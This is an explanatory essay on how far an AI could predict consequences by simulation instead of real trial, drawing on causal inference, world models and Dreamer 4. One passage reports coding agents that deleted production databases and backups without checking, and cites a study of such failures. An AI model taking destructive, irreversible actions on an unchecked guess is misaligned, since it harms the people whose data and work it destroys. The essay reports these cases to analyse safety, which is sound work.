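# Simulating consequences before acting: how far a friendly AI could replace real-world trial with internal simulation

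## What it means to simulate before acting

Simulating before acting means using a model of the world to predict what an action would lead to before deciding whether to take it. Engineers do this with scale models and software, people do it in their heads, and some AI systems do it with models they have learned from data. The alternative is trial, which means taking an action in the real world partly to learn what it does. Trial is more reliable because it shows the action's actual effects, but it shows them only after they have happened, and some can't be reversed. An AI that must not harm people therefore has a reason to make its errors in a simulation.

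Trial and error works well for dangers that recur often. Nick Bostrom observed in *Existential Risks* (2002) that human attitudes to risk grew out of long, repeated experience with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics. People can't learn in the same way from a disaster that can happen only once.

### Friendly AI and the refrigerator

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) introduced the term "Friendly AI" for "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves the internal design open, so a Friendly AI need not copy human friendship instincts. However, its goals must be reliably benevolent towards people, and Yudkowsky ruled out designs that stay safe only because the AI is unintelligent or believes something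 false.

Benevolent goals are not enough to prevent harm, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a refrigerator at a third-storey window. To avoid dropping it on someone, an AI has to know that heavy objects fall and that fast, blunt objects injure people, and it needs enough computing power and intelligence to predict the injury from those facts. It also has to notice that dropping a refrigerator calls for more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. If it looks no further ahead than it would for the bottle, it will miss even the most obvious consequence, whatever its knowledge and goals. People recognise actions that need more checking almost without effort. Yudkowsky thought that a machine without comparable hardware for perception could do worse by several orders of magnitude, and he proposed layers of checks on its plans as a partial remedy.

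A case similar to the refrigerator one occurred on 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, this took nine seconds and a single call to the firm's cloud provider. The agent had run into a credential mismatch while working on staging, the test copy of the system. Its explanation to the firm's staff, reprinted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had neither checked the volume nor read the provider's documentation. A language model's explanation of its own conduct may not describe what went on inside it, but this one fits the event, in which a destructive command went through with no confirmation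 step.

The provider recovered the data from its own backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) discusses the case alongside two others, from July 2025 and February 2026, in which agents also deleted production databases. In all three, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, but the data survived in storage the agent could not reach. The errors were therefore reversible, though not because the agents had foreseen them. A loss at a Swedish television production may have been permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that vanished with no working backup, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blames "the human factor", so the cause is in dispute.

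*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined a broader sample of 547 coding-agent failures, taken from issue reports on the software platform GitHub. It rated 326 of them, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity, and 31.1% involved loss of data. People are more likely to report harmful failures, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. They do show that when agents fail, the damage often can't simply be undone.

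Mistakes can still be useful. Yudkowsky counted honest mistakes among the least frightening failures an AI could have, since an AI that recognises one can trace its source and become less likely to repeat it. This assumes that the AI and the people around it survive to benefit from the lesson. Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments" as a safe way to get experience of this kind. He also wrote that an AI, unlike people, need not take risks to keep up with rivals, and could put off a dangerous action for weeks until its abilities improved.

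### The small-scale model in the head

The idea of trying things out internally is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. His main example was an engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will bear a train. The engineer could build the bridge and send a train across, but instead translates the situation into numbers or other symbols, reasons from them to further symbols, and translates the result back into the world, either by building to the design or by seeing the prediction come true.

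Craik defined a model as any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". It need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum followed the height of the tide. Such a device is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* worked with a model in a tank. Craik also warned that a working model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. And a model that matches in the aspects under consideration is useful only if those are the aspects that matter, which the person using it may not know.

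Animals seem to have internal models of their surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs Craik's proposal with Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that, after learning a maze, rats could take shortcuts they had never walked.

Karl Popper's *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968) describes scientists as criticising their theories and trying to let the false ones "die in their stead", whereas a believer, animal or human, perishes with his false beliefs. Daniel Dennett's *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) builds on this idea to rank kinds of minds. The designs of the simplest creatures are fixed at birth, so natural selection tests the whole animal. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat whatever worked. This works well, Dennett wrote, "so long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". Popperian creatures,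 the next level up, reject the worst options before risking them.

Dennett then asked where the feedback for this weeding comes from, since the world has not yet supplied any. His answer was an "inner environment" that favours, more often than not, the actions the real world would also have rewarded. It need not be a replica of the world, with a little hot stove that burns a little finger, but it must already contain a great deal of information about the world's regularities. An animal gets that information from its own past or its ancestors'. Simulation therefore reduces the number of new trials needed, but the knowledge it uses still comes from earlier trial or observation.

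Dennett (2018) readily acknowledged in *Comment to Clatterbuck* that the ladder is a simplification. A rat can learn to avoid a smell after a single bad experience. Dennett called this apparent foresight a simple substitute for a more comprehending model, and one that is easy to trick. An AI agent trained to avoid commands containing the word "delete" would have much the same protection, which would fail when a destructive command had a different name.

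### States, rewards and rollouts in one small case

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, supplies the standard vocabulary, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets most of it out. At each step the agent is in some *state*, meaning the situation as far as it matters for what happens next. It takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores that single step. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state is the expected total of rewards from there onward. (Many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the example below does not.)

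A *world model* is the internal part of an agent that predicts what follows from a given state and action. Applying it step after step produces a *rollout*, one imagined course of events. Oh uses "trajectory" only for a sequence that really happened. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a rollout or plan reaches.

Suppose an agent has to get a refrigerator out of a flat. It can push the refrigerator out of the window or carry it down the stairs. Either way, the refrigerator leaves the flat at step 1, and the consequences follow at step 2. The numbers are invented.

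| Action | Reward at step 1 | Possible outcomes at step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 10 (quick) | 99%: lands on empty pavement, 0; 1%: hits a passer-by, −10,000 | 10 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90 |
| Stairs | 6 (slow) | 90%: no damage, 0; 10%: scratched wall, −5 | 6 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = 5.5 |

An agent with a horizon of one step compares 10 with 6 and chooses the window. With a horizon of two steps, it compares −90 with 5.5 and takes the stairs. Its goals, including the penalty for hitting someone, are the same in both cases. In Yudkowsky's ideal goal system, the agent also weights the desirability of every possible result by its probability, adds up these values, and takes the action with the highest total.

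An agent that looks far enough ahead can still choose wrongly if its world model is inaccurate or its samples miss an unlikely injury. The two actions score equally when the chance of hitting someone is 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. If the world model wrongly puts that chance at 1 in 10,000, the window scores 9, which is higher than the alternative, and even a benevolent agent drops the refrigerator. An agent may also estimate the total by sampling rollouts, because real problems have too many outcomes to list. Even if its model is correct, the chance that a hundred rollouts of the window plan contain no injury is 0.99 to the power of 100, or roughly 37%, and the agent would then estimate the window's score as 10.

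Looking out of the window first is a better plan than either. If a glance doesn't reduce the payoff and is always right, the agent can push when the pavement is empty and use the stairs when it is not, for an expected total of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5.5, or about 9.96. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) calls such a move an epistemic action, meaning one taken to find something out. Its example is a driver changing lanes. A simulator may happen to sample futures in which the blind spot is empty, but the driver needs to notice the uncertainty and check. Looking is a harmless act, but it takes place in the real world, and no amount of simulation from the same knowledge could replace it.

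### Three uses of the word

Researchers say "simulation" for three activities that fail in different ways.

An agent can use a world model to predict the result of an act just before taking it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes two ways to do this. The model can generate a future for each candidate action so that the agent can choose among them, or it can screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. Looking only a step or two ahead takes little compute but misses later consequences, while a deep search explores exponentially more futures and needs correspondingly more compute. A wrong prediction leads to a bad act, though the agent may be able to correct its course once it sees what happened.

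Training a policy on imagined experience happens before the agent acts. Starting from a real observation, the program alternates between sampling an action from the policy and sampling the next state from the learned model, then adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Oh stresses that this reduces the need for real practice, which can be slow, costly or unsafe in robotics or driving, and that the same model can serve a new task once someone changes the reward. The finished policy may then run without a world model, in which case the agent doesn't predict consequences as it acts. Any foresight in its behavior comes from training, as do the errors it learned from the model.

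Testing an agent in an artificial world is different again, because the developers use the simulation to learn about the agent. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a language model simulates the environment. It checks that the agent's action is available and that its preconditions hold, works out the result, updates the state and returns a response. The test's designers limited it to results they had specified in advance and did not show it the grading criteria, so that it could not improvise feedback. *Implicit Intelligence* calls this component a world model, but *simulator* is a better word because the component is part of the test, not the agent. A simulator is any program that someone can run to produce a possible course of events, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. If the simulator is wrong, the developers may release an agent that is less safe than they think.

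### From a model to a checked decision

To replace real-world trials with simulation, an agent has to get a model, run it, choose an action based on the results, decide how much computation the choice warrants, and check the model against the world. An error at any step can lead to a bad decision.

Simulation requires a model of the world, and researchers disagree about whether language models, which now drive most AI agents, can have one. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Yann LeCun's view that systems which generate text piece by piece lack a world model in principle, and reviews evidence on both sides. Running a model means feeding its predictions back into it, so an early mistake can distort every later step. An agent that then picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to pick one that the model overrates. Simulation also takes computing time, which Yudkowsky treated as a limited resource.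 He counted refining a plan as an action in itself, worth taking only if the expected gain justifies the time.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) checked a simulated game against the real one. An agent played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which all players move at once, inside a language model that predicted each new position. The researchers then replayed the agent's orders in the real game engine. When the language model did not know the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in the simulation than they proved to be in the engine. A game engine allows this comparison to be repeated safely. With the refrigerator, the same comparison would require the real trial that the agent set out to avoid, so the evidence for trusting its model has to come from other cases that were safe to try and similar enough to be relevant.

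## What an agent can and cannot learn about the world without acting in it

A simulation can contain only what the agent's world model contains, so its value depends on where the model's knowledge came from. Programmers can write some of it in, and the agent can gather some by acting. Much of the rest comes from records of what other people and machines did. Records suit an AI that wants to avoid harm, because it can learn from maintenance logs and accident reports without endangering anyone. But they can badly mislead an agent about the effects of its own actions unless it also knows something about how the recorded events came about.

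### Two plants with the same log

In an imaginary plant, a pump, a valve and a heater are each on or off, and an hourly log records the state of all three. An agent needs the heater off during tomorrow's inspection, but it can control only the pump. In the log, when the pump is off, the heater is off 82% of the time. Should the agent switch off the pump?

Whether switching off the pump also turns off the heater depends on which part controls which. In one version of the plant, the valve copies the pump, the heater copies the valve, and each copy goes wrong 10% of the time. After the agent switches off the pump, the heater is off if both copies work (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both go wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the probability is 82%. In the other version, the valve copies the heater and the pump copies the valve, with the same error rates. Nothing copies the pump, so switching it off doesn't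 affect the heater, which is off half the time.

| | Pump drives valve, valve drives heater | Heater drives valve, valve drives pump |
|---|---|---|
| All three in the same state | 81% | 81% |
| Heater off, in hours when the log shows the pump off | 82% | 82% |
| Heater off, after the agent switches off the pump | 82% | 50% |

A longer log would not distinguish the two plants, because each of the eight combinations of on and off has the same frequency in both. A log fine enough to show which part changes first would rule out one of them, but not a third plant in which a hidden timer switches the pump and, a second later, the heater. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the two-plant example in abstract form, with three binary variables and error rates *a* and *b*. For most values of *a* and *b*, the intervention gives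 different results in the two structures.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Every system of causes and effects has a double of this kind. Bareinboim and colleagues make this precise with a *structural causal model*, which consists of a list of variables, a rule for computing each one from other variables and outside influences, and probabilities for those influences. Acting on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules alone. We can use such a model to answer questions at three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl identified: seeing (what does this symptom tell us about the disease?), doing (will my headache go if I take aspirin?) and imagining (would it have gone without the aspirin?).

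The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at the next layer open. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two layers, observation and intervention. When variables depend on one another, the proof constructs a second model in which a single hidden cause sets all of them, which preserves every correlation but removes their effects on one another. More data of the same kind or more computing time cannot answer these open questions.

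Learning from mistakes can require an AI to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and even flawless experimental data may not show this. Suppose a perfect trial of a treatment finds that half the patients survive with it and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. In the first case, a patient who took it and died would have died anyway; in the second, that patient would have lived without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so an AI that gave the treatment couldn't learn from them whether it caused that patient's death.

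Ibeling and Icard's *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It proves that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is topologically negligible. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that neural networks have a similar limit. For almost any true system, some neural causal model reproduces all the observations but gets the effects of interventions wrong. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a fixed-length description can answer every question about observations, but answering questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. These are worst cases, and the gap may be smaller in everyday systems.

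### Assumptions that close the gap

People learn causes from records by adding assumptions. Another invented case from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the conclusion can depend on an assumption. In this case, a drug would lower survival in a population of patients from 40% if nobody took it to 25% if a health official gave it to everyone. But the records make the drug look beneficial, because 74% of the patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who didn't.

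This happens because most patients who receive the drug are naturally resistant to the disease. Only a quarter of the population has this resistance, but resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so 74% of treated patients are resistant, compared with about 5% of untreated ones. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others.

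Now suppose the agent knows that doctors prescribed the drug based only on blood pressure and chance. It can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood pressure group. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the other patients, the rates are about 1.6% and 31%. The agent can get the correct overall survival rates from records alone by weighting each group's rates by its share of the population, 24% and 76%, which gives 25% with the drug and 40% without.

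But the records don't contain the fact about the doctors. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival model that produces exactly the same records, in which a hidden factor influences both prescription and survival and the drug has no effect on anyone. An agent that made the wrong assumption would be wrong about the drug even if its calculations were correct. A randomised trial removes the need for the assumption because a coin toss decides who gets the drug, but running one requires acting in the world.

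Weaker assumptions let an agent learn less. If it assumes that variables that look independent have no causal link, rather than effects that cancel out, it can often recover parts of the causal structure. At the other extreme, if it already knows the mechanisms, as physicists do for falling bodies, it can simulate any intervention. To predict the fall of a refrigerator pushed out of a window, it need only assume that the refrigerator obeys the same laws as other falling objects.

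### Actions that nobody took

An agent's record of its own actions is a better source for learning their effects than a record of events. Madapathi (2026) explains in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that observing an action and taking it support the same predictions about its outcome when the model accounts for the action and the full state of the system, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and its outcome. An ordinary predictor can then learn the effects of actions from logs if they cover the relevant actions and situations.

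How well an agent can learn from a log depends on the log's *coverage*, meaning which actions it includes. For example, an agent might have to choose between doing nothing, for a reward of 0, and taking an action that does not appear in its log. The action's reward is 1 in one possible world and −1 in another. The log is identical in both worlds, so any learning method must take the action with the same probability *q* in both. Compared with the best choice, the agent loses 1 − *q* on average in the first world and *q* in the second. These losses add up to 1, so the agent loses at least half a point on average in at least one of the worlds, whatever method it uses.

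If each entry in the log has probability *p* of showing the action, *N* independent entries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and no method can guarantee an expected loss below ½(1 − *p*)^*N*. For an action that appears once in 1,000 entries, the bound is 0.18 with a log of 1,000 entries. Getting it under 0.01 takes about 3,900 entries, or about 3.9 million if the action is a thousand times rarer. These figures are for an easy case, in which one observation of the action is enough to answer the question.

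Logs tend to contain the least data about harmful actions, which is the data an AI that must avoid harm needs most. The people who produced the logs were trying not to cause disasters, so the log of a well-run firm holds many thousands of routine database commands and perhaps no deletion of the production database. Learned simulators also depend on records of what people did. Dreamer 4, for example, is an agent that practised the video game Minecraft inside a model learned from recordings of people playing.

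An agent can go beyond its log by assuming that similar actions have similar effects. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable learned models are for this purpose. They trained models on fixed recordings of four simulated tasks, including moving between rooms and handling a cube. Then they took a recorded step, kept its start and result fixed, altered the action slightly, and checked which action the model matched best to the result. They found nearby actions that the model matched better than the one actually taken, but in the simulator these actions led to outcomes further from the recorded result. One likely cause is that a video frame mostly resembles the frame before it, so a model can predict well while making little use of the action.

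Better training can fix part of this problem without new data. Wang and colleagues added a training penalty for preferring such untaken actions, and planning success rates were 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points higher than with two existing methods, depending on the task. They also used the model's inconsistencies to choose which actions to try next, and data from those trials improved later planning more than data from random trials of nearby actions. The model can therefore help identify what the log is missing, but getting that data still requires running trials.

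### A test of causal structure in planning

Madapathi's main experiment tests whether an agent plans more safely when its world model has causal structure built in. The worlds are artificial, with 10 or 20 variables linked at random, so the true consequences of every action are known. In each episode, a planner receives six candidate actions and simulates each for three steps. It discards any that it predicts will push a "safety variable" over a threshold, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. If none remain, it takes no action. Each world has 300 episodes, and taking no action is the right response in a quarter of them.

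The causal model has a separate mechanism for each variable, learns which variables influence which, and treats an action as overriding the mechanism of the variable it sets. Madapathi compared it with three neural networks that treat an action as just another input. Each network was also tested with an external correction that overwrote the variables set by the action, so the network predicted only what followed. The table shows safety violations on a scale where a planner that knows the true mechanisms scores 0 and one that assumes actions change nothing scores 1. Training included no actions on two variables at once.

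| World model used by the planner | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one | 20 variables, action sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, built on the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best ordinary network, with correction | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best ordinary network, without correction | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
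| Causal, built on variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model's lead on familiar actions in the small worlds is within the noise, because it was safer than the best corrected network in only 8 of 15 paired runs. On unfamiliar actions that set two variables, it was safer than each network in at least 13 of 15 runs. This fits the theory, since a model that has learned each mechanism separately can combine them in ways that were absent from the data. The simple correction also accounted for much of the improvement in safety, and any designer who knows which variables an action sets could add it.

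In the bottom row, the causal model had to learn its own internal variables. An action aimed at one real variable then changed an internal variable that didn't correspond to it, and the planner was the least safe of all. An agent that works from camera images also has to learn its variables, so this failure could well occur outside the laboratory.

Madapathi has withdrawn the 36-fold reduction in safety violations reported in an earlier version of the study. The causal model in that version had learned no links between variables in any run, and the dangerous values in the test lay outside the networks' training range. When Madapathi moved those values inside the range, the violation rate of one network, a small Transformer, fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, which showed that its apparent failure to understand interventions was due to missing training data.

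Even the corrected results come from favorable conditions. The artificial worlds follow the same kind of equations as the causal model, the agent sees every variable, and the tests did not involve a language model. The training data also included a random intervention at about half of its 10,000 steps, and that many trials could do serious harm in a hospital or a power station. A causal model given the true links from the start still scored 0.24 in the small worlds, so most of the remaining error did not come from getting the causal links wrong.

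### What a capable agent must already know

If an agent succeeds at many different tasks, its picture of the world can't be entirely wrong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Their agent receives goals made of several subgoals in sequence, up to a maximum of *n*. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can see which actions this agent chooses can then work out the probability *P* of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

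√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is like offering someone bets. A researcher who wants to know how often pushing a stuck door opens it gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: the door opens at most *k* times in a series of pushes, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, and a capable agent will usually choose the more likely one. The researcher raises *k* until the choice changes, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents managed longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them.

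The theorem guarantees much less about rare events than about common ones. For an agent that handles 51 subgoals with δ = 0.1, the error bound on a 50% probability is about 10.5 percentage points. The bound on a 1% probability is about 2.1 points, twice the probability itself, so the agent could be treating a 1% event as impossible. In the refrigerator example, the agent would have to succeed at goals with about 240 subgoals for the bound to rule out an error large enough to make the window plan win. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may never have to learn some unlikely transitions.

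The theorem does not cover serious accidents, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This rules out *traps*, situations from which no later action can recover what was lost. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and that the environment's rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. The extended result still assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

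The theorem also doesn't explain how the agent got its knowledge. In the experiment, the agents learned from records of random actions, so someone or something had already carried out the trials. The proof shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't show that the agent has full causal knowledge. Two variables can change in the same step, and an agent can reach its goals without knowing which causes the other. It would need that knowledge if someone altered the environment.

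### How far thinking can replace experiment

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently strong reasoner would need very little data. In the story, stars around the Earth begin to flicker at one bit per second, and over a month and a half they transmit a single picture of another universe. Earth's people, whose average IQ is 140, have ten years to analyze it before the next one arrives. After a handful of pictures, they have worked out a good part of the other universe's physics. Much later, they design nanomachines in a simulation of that physics and trick an alien into mixing the ingredients. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

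The arithmetic behind this is sound. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but twenty such bits are enough to single out one hypothesis among a million, and a few video frames contain millions of bits. People extract only a tiny part of that information. But a bit helps only if the hypotheses predict different values for it. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could register. Later critics of the essay added that Newton's law is far shorter to write down, so a reasoner that favours simple explanations would keep preferring it. Defenders answer that both theories would fit into a very short program, so the reasoner would keep considering both.

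Both sides can be right, because having a hypothesis on the list is much easier than knowing that it is true. An agent about to do something dangerous needs to know which hypothesis holds in the cases where they disagree. A preference for simplicity is another assumption of the kind that the causal hierarchy theorem requires. It is often a good one, but it doesn't help the agent choose between the two plants, which are equally simple. The physicists in the story also depend on fresh data. They have to make major revisions to their equations after the third picture, and they read the results of the aliens' experiments before they build anything.

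The writer Kevin Kelly made the opposite case in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his site The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no one could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data did not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run quickly, but testing it against real cells would still take as long as the processes in those cells. Kelly did expect a superhuman AI to accelerate discovery, perhaps significantly, but he denied that the results would come immediately.

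The scenario that Kelly mocked included an AI solving the problem of protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to solving a central part of it, predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. This is evidence against Kelly's argument, since computation now replaces an enormous number of new experiments. But it also supports him, because AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent about five decades determining. His argument does not apply to pure mathematics, where proofs require no experiments.

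Richens and colleagues use their theorem to reach a position similar to Kelly's. They write that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while acting, and the speed at which it can interact with the environment limits how fast it can learn this way. Neither they nor Kelly say how many experiments the agent would need, and Kelly treats the number of trials that science needs as if a better reasoner would need just as many. A better reasoner can choose trials that separate the remaining hypotheses. In the plant, the agent can't learn from a century of logs whether the pump drives the heater. But switching the pump off is harmless, so the agent can do it twenty times and count how often the heater is off, which gives the right answer about 94% of the time.

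## Planning and training inside a learned model

An agent can use its world model to plan each action just before taking it, so it doesn't have to try the action out in the world first. It can also train in imagination beforehand, practicing inside the model instead of in the world until it has a good policy.

### Planning one action at a time

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual planning loop, known as model-predictive control:

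1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose many sequences of actions, each as long as the horizon.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and add up the rewards it predicts.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe what really happened and start again from there.

If there are few actions and the horizon is short, the agent can simulate every action sequence. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) does this for an agent with four moves and a horizon of three, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rollouts per step. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its planner has to sample. In the cross-entropy method, the planner draws random sequences, keeps the few that score best, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats the process several times.

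The planner uses only the first action of each sequence because the later actions depend on predicted states, and a new observation is more reliable than a prediction. Replanning after each observation can correct errors that build up gradually, but not an error in a single irreversible step. In the refrigerator example, the first action of the bad plan is the push, so the next observation comes too late.

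Planning of this kind works on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested a learned model on robot arms in two laboratories, using a model that had not been trained for those set-ups. On average, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that acts without planning, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on 15,022 hours of robot video, 6,692 of which included a record of the robot's actions. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result comes closest to it. Success on a real arm rose with the size of the model. With the smaller models, the arm often opened its gripper by accident after grasping an object and dropped it, which rarely happened with models of 2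 billion parameters or more. However, the planner scores a plan only by how the scene looks at the end of the rollout, so a plan that breaks something out of the camera's view scores as well as a careful one, however accurate the model is.

### Practising in imagination

Imagination training puts the simulation before the action:

1. Collect real experience and fit a world model to it.
2. Pick a starting point from that experience.
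3. Let the policy choose actions and the model predict the resulting states and rewards, up to the horizon.
4. Make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the others less likely.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then use the policy in the world without the model.

Training inside a learned model goes back at least to Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. A Dyna agent learns from each real step and then from further steps that its model generates. Google DeepMind's MuZero later combined a learned model with search. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to the rules, using a model that predicts only the quantities it needs for planning.

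A policy trained in imagination acts quickly because it doesn't have to search. A planner, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, uses the model's predictions to make its next choice. Correcting the model therefore improves the planner's choices from the next step on, but the policy keeps the errors it learned from the model until it is retrained.

Planning also allows a safety check. Madapathi's planner could discard a plan because it predicted where the plan would lead, whereas a policy on its own outputs only an action. A designer can combine the two by letting a policy propose actions and a world model choose among them. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports that having a world model choose among eight proposals raised a policy's success rate from 65% to 77% in simulated robot tasks.

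### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 is a good test of how far imagined practice can replace real practice, because the agent never acted in the real environment while it was learning. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it the task of finding a diamond in Minecraft. A player starts with nothing and has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

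The only data were 2,541 hours of play that paid contractors had recorded for an earlier OpenAI project, a tenth of which Hafner and colleagues held back for evaluation. Training had three phases:

1. **Learning the world model.** One network learned to compress the video frames, and another learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. **Learning to imitate.** The agent learned to predict what the contractors did in 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace. It also learned to predict rewards, which came from the game events noted in the recordings.
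3. **Practising in imagination.** The policy played inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. The learned reward predictor scored what happened, and a value estimate stood in for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy, so that it stayed within reasonable behaviour.

In the second phase, half of the training sequences showed a player completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues left these sequences out when training the world model's predictions, to keep the model from becoming too optimistic. A model trained mostly on successful play can learn to predict success whatever the agent does.

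The agent was then tested in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. A fixed list of subgoals determined what it worked on next. The table shows how often it reached each stage, compared with two agents that only imitated the contractors.

| Stage reached | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination |
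|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination helped a lot in the later stages but hardly at all in the early ones. It also cut the average time for successful attempts at an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. But learning to predict the game had raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9% even before any imagined practice. The diamond result is much weaker, at seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes.

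Dreamer 4 needed no trials of its own because it learned from recordings of people. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds by playing for about 1,400 hours, with simpler controls for crafting. Dreamer 4 used more hours of real experience than that, all of it recorded from people. Learning this way can still be much safer, because skilled people make fewer dangerous mistakes than an agent that starts out pressing buttons at random. The recordings can also be reused, and several research groups have trained agents on them. But the method needs people who can already do the task, or at least most of its steps, at an acceptable risk.

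Only some of the recordings need to include the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave the model the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions improved more than 80% as much as they did with the full set of actions. They hope future models will learn from ordinary web videos, which would give them many more of other people's trials to learn from.

The researchers still had to run their agent in the real game to find out how well it played. The test took up to 1,000 hours of game time, most of it spent failing to find a diamond. Failure is harmless in Minecraft, but a test of the same length on a robot among people would not be harmless. More imagined play could not have replaced the test, because the world model is, in the researchers' words, "far from a full clone of the game", with a short memory and imprecise predictions of what the player is carrying.

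### Better results in 2026

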